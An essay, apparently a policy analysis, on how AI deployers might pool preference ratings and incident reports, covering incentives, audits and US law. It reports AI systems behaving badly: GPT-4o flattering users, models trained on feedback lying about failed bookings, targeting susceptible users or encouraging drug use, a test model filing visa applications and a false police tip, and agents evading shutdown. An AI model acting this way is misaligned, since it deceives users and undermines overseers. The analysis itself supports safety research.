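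Ratings are more reliable when users can check the answer. On the platform behind *BigCodeArena* (2025), users compare programs they can run. Two experienced programmers relabelled 470 sessions. They agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time and with each other 83% of the time, so the users' votes were about as reliable as an expert's.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) had people rate how confidently they could follow advice on problems such as a partner tracking their phone. The raters agreed poorly with each other, and they did not rate answers that experts considered perfect significantly higher than the others. Users may never discover that safety advice was incomplete, whereas a program crash is visible to them.

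### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of sincere feedback rewarding the wrong thing. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data and an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI does not present them as the only cause.

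OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback instead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

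The trial with users could not expose the fault because, like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers. A pool that trained a model on ratings and then judged it by ratings would repeat this mistake with data from many more companies.

### Models that learn to exploit feedback

Earlier work with simulated users had suggested that models could learn worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open-weight models using approval from users simulated by other AI models. A booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use when users wanted that encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone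 else.

The remedies worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety data improved scores on standard tests but didn't remove much of the harmful behaviour. The researchers had chosen situations where they expected trouble, so the experiments show that such behaviour can occur but don't measure how often.

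Evidence from real users has since shown milder forms of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model at Meta to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried two different weights for the heart reward.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
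|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes mid-conversation. The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to proper refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract those lower scores.

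In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. An AI classifier flagged those that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's fear of persecution. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had apparently sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because they had not noticed anything wrong.

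These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. In a separate test on made-up prompts, a standard reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. Sharma and colleagues also found that distorted belief, the most common type of severe case, occurred in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But training directly on pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward these conversations.

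Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can enlarge a modest bias in the ratings. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, ideal training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(k × gap)

The gap is how much higher the reward model scores agreement, and k is the training pressure, the inverse of the penalty β described earlier. If the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time and the gap is 1, it will agree 40% of the time when k is 1 and 65% when k is 2. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. The reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of these questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of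 several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the false belief. Every rating a deployer collects from its users is made this way. Independent raters should reduce the bias, although Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. Lambert also lists it as an open question, and notes that using separate raters makes long conversations hard to collect, because the rater has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

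### Fifty contributors with 2% each

Research has shown that deliberately corrupted examples can change a model's behaviour even when they are a very small fraction of its training data. A pool therefore cannot assume that honest records will outweigh planted ones, and should limit each contributor's influence and check their contributions.

Suppose a pool caps each contributor at 2% of the total, and 50 deployers each contribute 2,000 comparisons. At 49 of them, 60% of ratings favour the more cautious answer. The fiftieth, a clinic, has faulty software that records every choice of the cautious answer as a choice of the other one, so none of its ratings appear to favour caution. This lowers the pooled figure only to 58.8%. Without the cap, the clinic could contribute 20,000 comparisons, or 17% of the pool, and lower the figure to about 50%.

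The cap limits the damage to the average, but the clinic's records may all be about medicine doses. If the other 49 deployers have ten records each on that subject, the clinic supplies 2,000 of the 2,490 records, or 80%. A second cap of 5% within each subject would admit only 25 of the clinic's records. That cap would also exclude most of what an honest clinic could contribute, so the pool could instead hold the extra records until an expert has checked a sample. Caps also have to apply to owners, because a company with five subsidiaries in the pool would control 10% of the data.

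To measure the clinic's influence, the pool can train one model on everything and another without the clinic's records, then compare them. Doing this for every contributor takes 51 training runs. The safety training that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues priced at $3 to $20 a run would cost about $150 to $1,000 in total, but larger runs would cost far more. The pool could save money by leaving out ten contributors at a time and searching within a group only if removing it changed the result.

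Suppose the full model fails 10% of 1,000 safety tests, and the model trained without the clinic fails 8%. If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the gap could be chance. With 50 such comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, two or three harmless contributors would look suspicious. Avoiding these false alarms would require a gap of about 4 points with 1,000 tests, or 1.3 points with 10,000. The pool should also repeat the suspicious runs, since training the same model twice can give different results.

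Even a clear result shows only that the clinic's records matter. Removing the pool's only crisis helpline might change the model just as much, because its users have different needs. The test can also miss several kinds of fault:

- If two contributors have the same fault, removing one leaves the other's records in place, and the model may hardly change.
- If users everywhere reward flattery, all 51 models will flatter. This test would not have caught the fault in GPT-4o.
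- If a planted behaviour appears only in situations that the tests don't cover, the scores will look normal.

### Tracing and checking records

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For a rating, it should include the deployer, date, model version, collection software, any later edits, and whether a user, an employee or an AI model made the judgement. The deployer can add a digital signature so that anyone can detect later changes, though a signature cannot show that the rating was honest. The pool can use the history to withdraw a faulty batch quickly and find hidden connections between deployers. If 20 of the 50 deployers bought labels from the same company, that company supplied up to 40% of the data, and the pool should run the leave-one-out test on that company too.

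Automatic checks can find duplicates, bursts of identical ratings and text that a machine probably wrote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from paid annotators, asked for a written reason with 28% of the judgements and had staff review the reasons. It removed more than 350 annotators for repeatedly failing quality or performance checks, and the grounds included copied reasons and suspected use of AI tools. Some people use AI just to polish text in a second language, so a pool should send suspect records to a reviewer rather than delete them automatically.

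Strict filters can also remove honest dissent. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) began with 1.15 million ratings of clothing images. The researchers dropped annotators who failed questions with obvious answers, gave the same response more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time, which left about 480,000 ratings. They then discarded the questionnaires with the least agreement, and average agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that rise was automatic, because removing the questionnaires with the least agreement raises the average. In a pool, the majority rule could expel a deployer whose users have unusual but genuine preferences.

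Experts should therefore review a random sample from every contributor. For *SciArena* (2025), three of the researchers each reviewed 50 votes on answers to scientific questions. They had a separate category for acceptable votes where a different vote would also have been reasonable. Without such a category, an audit would count ordinary disagreement as error. If a pool's experts disagreed with each other as often as the two programmers did, an honest contributor would have about eight or nine disputed labels in a sample of 50.

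Clear faults, such as invented conversations or reversed labels, are easier to count. If 10% of a contributor's records are clearly faulty, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If 1% are faulty, the chance is 39%, and at 0.1% it is 5%. Auditing 50 records from each of the 50 deployers would cost about $25,000 at $10 a record. The audit would catch careless contributors but would probably miss planted records that were few and well hidden.

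The pool can improve its odds of finding bad contributions by also choosing some records that look doubtful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs it ranked wrongly both times. Many of those wrongly ranked pairs were ambiguous. Experts should start with records where both models disagree with the human label, but the pool should not let the models overrule a person, given how often an AI judge failed to recognise a successful repair.

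Red-team records are easier to verify because a tester can repeat the attack many times on the stated model version. An auditor can check an incident report by asking for the log and contacting the affected organisation. The pool could use an unconfirmed report as a lead for new tests, but should keep it out of training data and published counts.

### Anonymity makes audits harder

With secure aggregation, the coordinator cannot test what happens when it leaves out one deployer. As a compromise, it could combine updates in ten random groups of five. If one group's total looks odd, the coordinator shuffles the deployers into new groups and tries again. If the same deployer is behind both odd totals, there is a 70% chance that no other deployer was in both groups. But this method would single out an honest hospital with unusual patients just as easily. Comparing many overlapping totals could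 also eventually reveal individual updates.

An independent auditor could instead hold the list that connects contributors to their codes. The auditor would visit a deployer chosen at random, compare some of its contributions with the original logs, and tell the pool only whether they matched. This would expose invented records even when their text looks natural. Deployers would have to keep the originals for a while after de-identifying the shared copies, which increases the harm from a leak. A fixed limit of perhaps 90 days would reduce that risk. If a user withdraws, the deployer should still delete their originals at once.

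The pool would also need to limit how many ratings each person can contribute, without learning who they are. Each deployer could enforce the limit itself and let the auditor check that it does. A person with accounts at several deployers could still exceed the limit, but catching them would require deployers to compare users' identities, which is too intrusive for the small benefit.

### Paying for expert labels

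Ten thousand expert comparisons at $10 each would cost $100,000, or $2,000 for each of the 50 deployers. For safety training, this is probably a better use of money than another million thumbs ratings. Experts can recognise incomplete advice that users cannot, and they have no personal stake in having a user's mistaken belief confirmed. They are also harder to manipulate because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and so cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. This protection is weaker for annotators who chat with the model directly.

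Paid labels can still be poor. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. Experts share some common biases, such as a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. They also don't know what a particular user wanted, which is why users' complaints helped models fix problems that the models had missed on their own.

A pool should use complaints to find where models fail, and have experts decide which answer the model should learn to prefer. For example, if many users of a health chatbot object to its refusals, a pharmacist could read a sample and separate the overcautious refusals from the correct ones. Users' ratings could still guide tone and format if the pool gave them a low weight and tested separately for flattery.

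## Why would a deployer contribute, and what deters it?

Before a deployer shares any data, it has to pay lawyers to check its contracts and engineers to prepare its logs. It bears these costs alone, while every member of the pool benefits. Each deployer therefore has a reason to withhold its own data and use what the others provide, which economists call the free-rider problem.

### Ten deployers and a cost of four

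Suppose ten deployers could form a pool. Each deployer that contributes loses 4 units of value, and each contribution gives 1 unit to every member, including the contributor. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 units and loses 4, a net gain of 6.

If anyone can use the pool, a deployer gains 9 by staying out while the other nine contribute, but only 6 by joining them. Staying out is better however many others contribute, because a deployer gets back only 1 of the 4 it puts in. All ten can work this out, so none of them contributes or gains anything.

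If only contributors have access, a newcomer's gain is the number of members, counting itself, minus 4:

| Members, counting the newcomer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's gain | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A deployer gains from joining once the pool has at least five members. Members of a full pool would stay, since any that left would give up a gain of 6. But an empty pool would stay empty, because the first deployer to join would lose 3.

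Five founders could solve this by each promising to contribute if the other four do. No founder has to contribute if another backs out, and if all five contribute, each gains 1 from the start. Alternatively, a foundation or government could cover the first three members' losses of 3, 2 and 1, a total of 6. If the costs and benefits recur every year, ten members would together gain 60 a year, and the subsidy could stop.

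Restricting access to members encourages deployers to join only if they want something the pool can withhold, such as tests, warnings or a shared safety filter. If a developer uses the pooled data to train a safer open-weight model, everyone can download it, so a deployer that wants only the safer model can still wait for others to contribute. Withholding warnings also endangers the users of non-members, who had no say in whether their deployer joined. The pool should send urgent warnings to everyone, even though this weakens the incentive to join.

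The rule also gives members a reason to contribute worthless records. A deployer that spends 1 on such records while the other nine contribute properly gains 9 − 1 = 8, more than the honest members gain. A pool that rewards contributions therefore has to audit them.

Deployers also differ in size. Suppose one large company's records are worth 5 to every other member but nothing to the company itself, which has already analysed them. The other nine deployers are small, their contributions are still worth 1 each to everyone, and all ten still pay 4. A small deployer gains 2 from pooling with the large company alone, but the large company gains only if at least five small deployers join. In the full pool, the large company gains 5 and each small deployer gains 10.

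A large founder would therefore solve the start-up problem for everyone else, but it has the least reason to go first and could demand money or control in return. It would have more reason to join if the pool included data missing from its own logs, such as failures in hospitals. Small deployers may also face higher costs than the example assumes. If legal review raised a clinic's cost to 15, the clinic would not join even the full pool, because the contents are worth only 14 to it.

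### What a contributor could lose

Contributing data carries several risks that are hard to quantify. Companies treat good preference data as a competitive asset, and some already receive far more of it from Arena than others do. When Congress considered a bill that would make developers share data with auditors, a director at the industry group NetChoice warned that it could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A rival can also learn from a deployer's logs which customers use a product and where it fails them.

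Customer contracts are a more ordinary obstacle. A deployer that serves other businesses has usually promised to keep their conversations confidential, and an incident report may describe a customer's systems even if it includes no conversations. A deployer with 300 business customers might have to amend its contract with each of them. The customers with the most sensitive uses would probably be the most likely to refuse, so the pool would lose some of its most useful evidence.

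Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Officials had not processed any of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, publicly called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

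Five days later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer, so Anthropic's disclosure did not start it, as *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) notes. But the FTC wanted much the same records that an incident pool would collect. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

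The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations. A pool holding reports from fifty companies would be an obvious target, since a single subpoena could cover all fifty companies' reports.

Private lawsuits and state prosecutors add to the risk. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety. If a deployer had told a pool in March that its model gave dangerous advice, a user injured in June could use the report to prove that the deployer knew. The user's lawyers could often obtain the underlying logs anyway, so the report would mainly add the deployer's own analysis of what went wrong. Staying silent is also risky, because a court may treat hidden knowledge more harshly than shared knowledge, but a deployer's lawyer can prevent a report more easily than an incident.

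### Competition law

Competition law prohibits rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and company lawyers worry that authorities could mistake other contact between competitors for collusion. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this fear is a central reason AI developers do not work together more on security. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject, but it cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole said that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify attempts to copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter them.

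US authorities have offered little reassurance. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on its plans, but the answer often takes months.

Most deployers have less to fear from antitrust law than the largest developers do. A hospital, a bank and a tutoring app hardly compete with each other, and a record of a failed safety test contains no prices. A pool could also notify the authorities under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which can limit damages in a later lawsuit to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. An article in Just Security describes this route as unsuitable for developers whose researchers need to contact each other quickly and informally, but a pool would need a formal agreement anyway.

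Analysts need members' monthly usage totals to compare incident rates, but these totals would also reveal market shares, so only the pool's own staff should see them. Letting only contributors use the pool could also look like a boycott if the pool became essential and kept out a rival of its founders. Clear entry rules that any competent deployer can meet would reduce this risk.

### Who may train on a model's answers?

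Preference data contains answers written by models, and the models' developers may restrict how others use those answers. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 3, an open-weight model, also prohibited using its answers to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Many Qwen models have a standard open-source licence without such conditions.

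These terms have become politically sensitive because of distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic found that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable when developing the open-weight Kimi K3. In October, members of both US parties proposed that NIST write guidance on countering distillation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

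A pool that collects users' ratings is very different from a network of fake accounts. But a deployer might send easy questions to an open-weight model and hard ones to a closed model, then contribute both sets of answers without checking the terms. A pool that passed such answers to a Chinese developer would attract suspicion whatever its purpose. Labels from a closed model acting as a judge can cause the same problem.

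The simplest remedy is to record which model wrote each answer and leave out any that members may not train on. This would reduce safety only slightly, since the experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that developers do better when they train each model on its own answers.

### The gap in US liability protection

Fear of competition law once discouraged companies from sharing information about cyberattacks too. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Their statement did not protect companies from private lawsuits, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The law protects companies from liability, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other.

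The law's long-term authority expired in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, refuses to support a longer renewal unless it bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

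Even a full renewal would leave much of a pool's data unprotected. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that Congress should update them. Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would extend protection from competition law to six severe AI risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. The two laws would probably apply to a pool's records as follows:

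| Record | 2015 law | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that steals customers' data through an AI agent | Probably covered | Covered only if linked to a listed risk |
| A jailbreak that produces help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
| An agent that evades its operator's attempts to stop it | Doubtful | Covered if it substantially reduces control |
| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Not covered | Not covered |
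| Ordinary preference ratings | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill would create only a defence against competition claims. Injured users could still sue, the FTC could demand documents, and customers could claim breach of contract. To use the defence, a company would have to prove it shared the information in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk. An earlier version, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines "exclusively" as allowing no more than an insubstantial amount of other use. A pool that used the same records both to block weapons advice and to make a chatbot more pleasant could fail that test.

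Supporters of the Banks and Schiff bill include Google and Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre for sharing threat information (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Senators tried to attach an AI exemption from competition law to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but the exemption does not appear to have become law.

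The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay a model's release, which makes it more contentious than a law on sharing alone. AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, but the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Supporters of pooling would do better to ask for a narrower law that covers only shared failure records.

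### How other industries encouraged reporting

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching an airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too low, but noticed in time. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tried to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party, and the FAA paid for it.

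Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send safety reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish many of the reports. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, someone who reported it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have had another in the past five years.

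The system has collected more than two million reports, and receives roughly 100,000 in a typical recent year. This is strong evidence that people will describe their mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain something by it. The report counts do not show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many reasons. Some pilots probably file mainly to protect their licences, but their reports may still be useful.

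The SAFE draft is modelled on NASA's system, but SAFE could not offer the same immunity, because only a regulator can promise not to punish. The Linux Foundation says existing legal and regulatory obligations would still apply. Pilots also risk losing their licences, whereas deployers mostly fear lawsuits, which NASA's system does not prevent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a promise from the FTC and state authorities not to use promptly reported near misses against the deployer. This would do little harm to injured people, since a near miss by definition injures nobody.

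American hospitals have stronger legal protection. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot order its disclosure or admit it as evidence. The patient's medical record stays available, so an injured patient can still sue. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 97% of those considered it valuable. The 97% figure reflects hospitals' opinions rather than measured reductions in harm. About two in five hospitals had not joined despite the protection.

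An AI pool could divide its material the same way, protecting the deployer's analysis but not the original log. Congress would have to create this protection, because a contract between members cannot bind a court. Congress would also have to decide how the protection applies to mandatory reports. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the hospital law did not protect error reports that state law already required.

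Security companies rely more on exchange. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires every member to contribute, as in the model's contributors-only rule. Daniel has seen little change in sharing since the 2015 law's long-term authority expired, but suspects the uncertainty has discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing. His observation is a weak test of whether the law matters, because short extensions have kept it in force most of the time.

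The government's automated exchange shows that legal protection is not enough. The number of threat indicators it shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The Frontier Model Forum has built safeguards for intellectual property and competition law into its exchange, but without figures on sharing, outsiders cannot tell how much these safeguards help.

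Medical journals' data-sharing requirements have partly worked. Naudet and colleagues reported in *The BMJ* in 2018 that they could obtain data from 17 of 37 trials published in two journals that require sharing. US law goes further and requires many trial sponsors to publish summary results within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors met the deadline for 41% of trials and eventually published results for 64%, and that the government had not fined anyone. Research funders have more leverage because they can withhold the next grant, but few commercial deployers depend on grants.

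### Would mandatory reports be worth reading?

The main argument against forcing deployers to report is that they would reveal as little as possible. A company that faces penalties for not reporting and lawsuits over what it reports will have its lawyers write the shortest text that meets the rule. It will classify borderline cases as too minor to report. It may also stop looking for failures, since it cannot report failures it has not found. The result could be thousands of forms in which companies state that a model gave an inappropriate answer and that they have addressed it, without giving the prompt, system prompt or model version.

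Vague rules would make this worse. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Super Intelligence Force's demand that AI companies immediately report incidents is similarly incomplete. Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the task force's leaders is to build an early-warning system for breaches and jailbreaks, but that the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting.

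Defenders of mandates can reply that fear of punishment makes reports defensive, and that a government can require reports without punishing the people who file them. A 2001 Danish law made reporting compulsory in aviation, kept the reports confidential and protected people who reported their own mistakes. In the following year, Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Because the law introduced compulsion and protection together, their effects can't be separated, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the view that compulsory reporting silences people.

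A mandate can also focus on facts that leave little room for careful wording, such as which model version a deployer ran and how many conversations it handled in a month, which an auditor can check. Requiring deployers to disclose usage totals and model versions, and to report severe harm quickly, would provide the denominators that volunteers rarely supply. It would also reach careless deployers, who would never join a voluntary pool.

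It is harder to compel a deployer to explain why an agent overstepped than to report that it did, because a deployer that wants to hide something can always write a vague explanation. In aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots voluntarily report near misses to NASA. A similar division would suit AI, with mandatory incident reports and voluntary explanations, provided that penalties fall on deployers that conceal incidents or avoid looking for them, and not on those that find many.

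### Who should run it, and who pays?

Whoever holds the reports should not be able to punish the contributors or profit from their secrets. This rules out the FTC and any developer that competes with some of the members. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence may allow AI companies to create a self-regulatory body. That body would be a poor choice if it also enforced standards, because deployers would have to report their own failures to an organization that could punish them, as pilots did before NASA took over collecting the reports.

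Existing organisations could handle some of the work. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the US government does not need a new centre for AI threats, because sector centres like IT-ISAC already have members, trusted procedures and forums for discussing AI. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but starting with an organisation that already has members would avoid much of the start-up problem. However, these centres specialise in attacks, so they have little reason to collect preference data or reports of failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot flattering distressed users. An independent non-profit could run those parts of the pool and pass reports of attacks to the sector centres. Its board should include small deployers and people who represent users.

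Based on the earlier estimates, twenty deployers would need about $580,000: $470,000 for the platform, $10,000 for one round of audits and $100,000 for expert labels. Split equally, that is $29,000 each, before paying any permanent staff. Charging by usage could drive a large company away, even though it looks fair. A company with 40% of the conversations would pay $232,000 while contributing the most valuable records, and in the model the large company already gained least from joining.

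Deployers should therefore pay a small flat fee, with developers and public funds covering most of the rest. Developers should pay because they get evidence about their models that they cannot collect themselves. Public money is justified because a safer open-weight model helps everyone who downloads it, including those who contributed nothing. No single developer should fund most of the pool, since it could threaten to withdraw if analysts found something embarrassing.

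It is less clear whether developers owe contributors anything further. Open-weight developers have already given deployers a free model, and paying for each record would encourage deployers to submit duplicates and trivial incidents. But a deployer that reports a failure needs to know whether the next version will still have it. A developer that trains on the pool should reply to every confirmed report within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, and say whether it has fixed the problem, plans to fix it or considers the behaviour correct. It should also let contributors test a new version on their own reported failures before release.

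A developer could go further and make contributing a condition of its model's licence. This would remove the free-rider problem among that model's users. But a hospital that didn't want to share could download another company's model.
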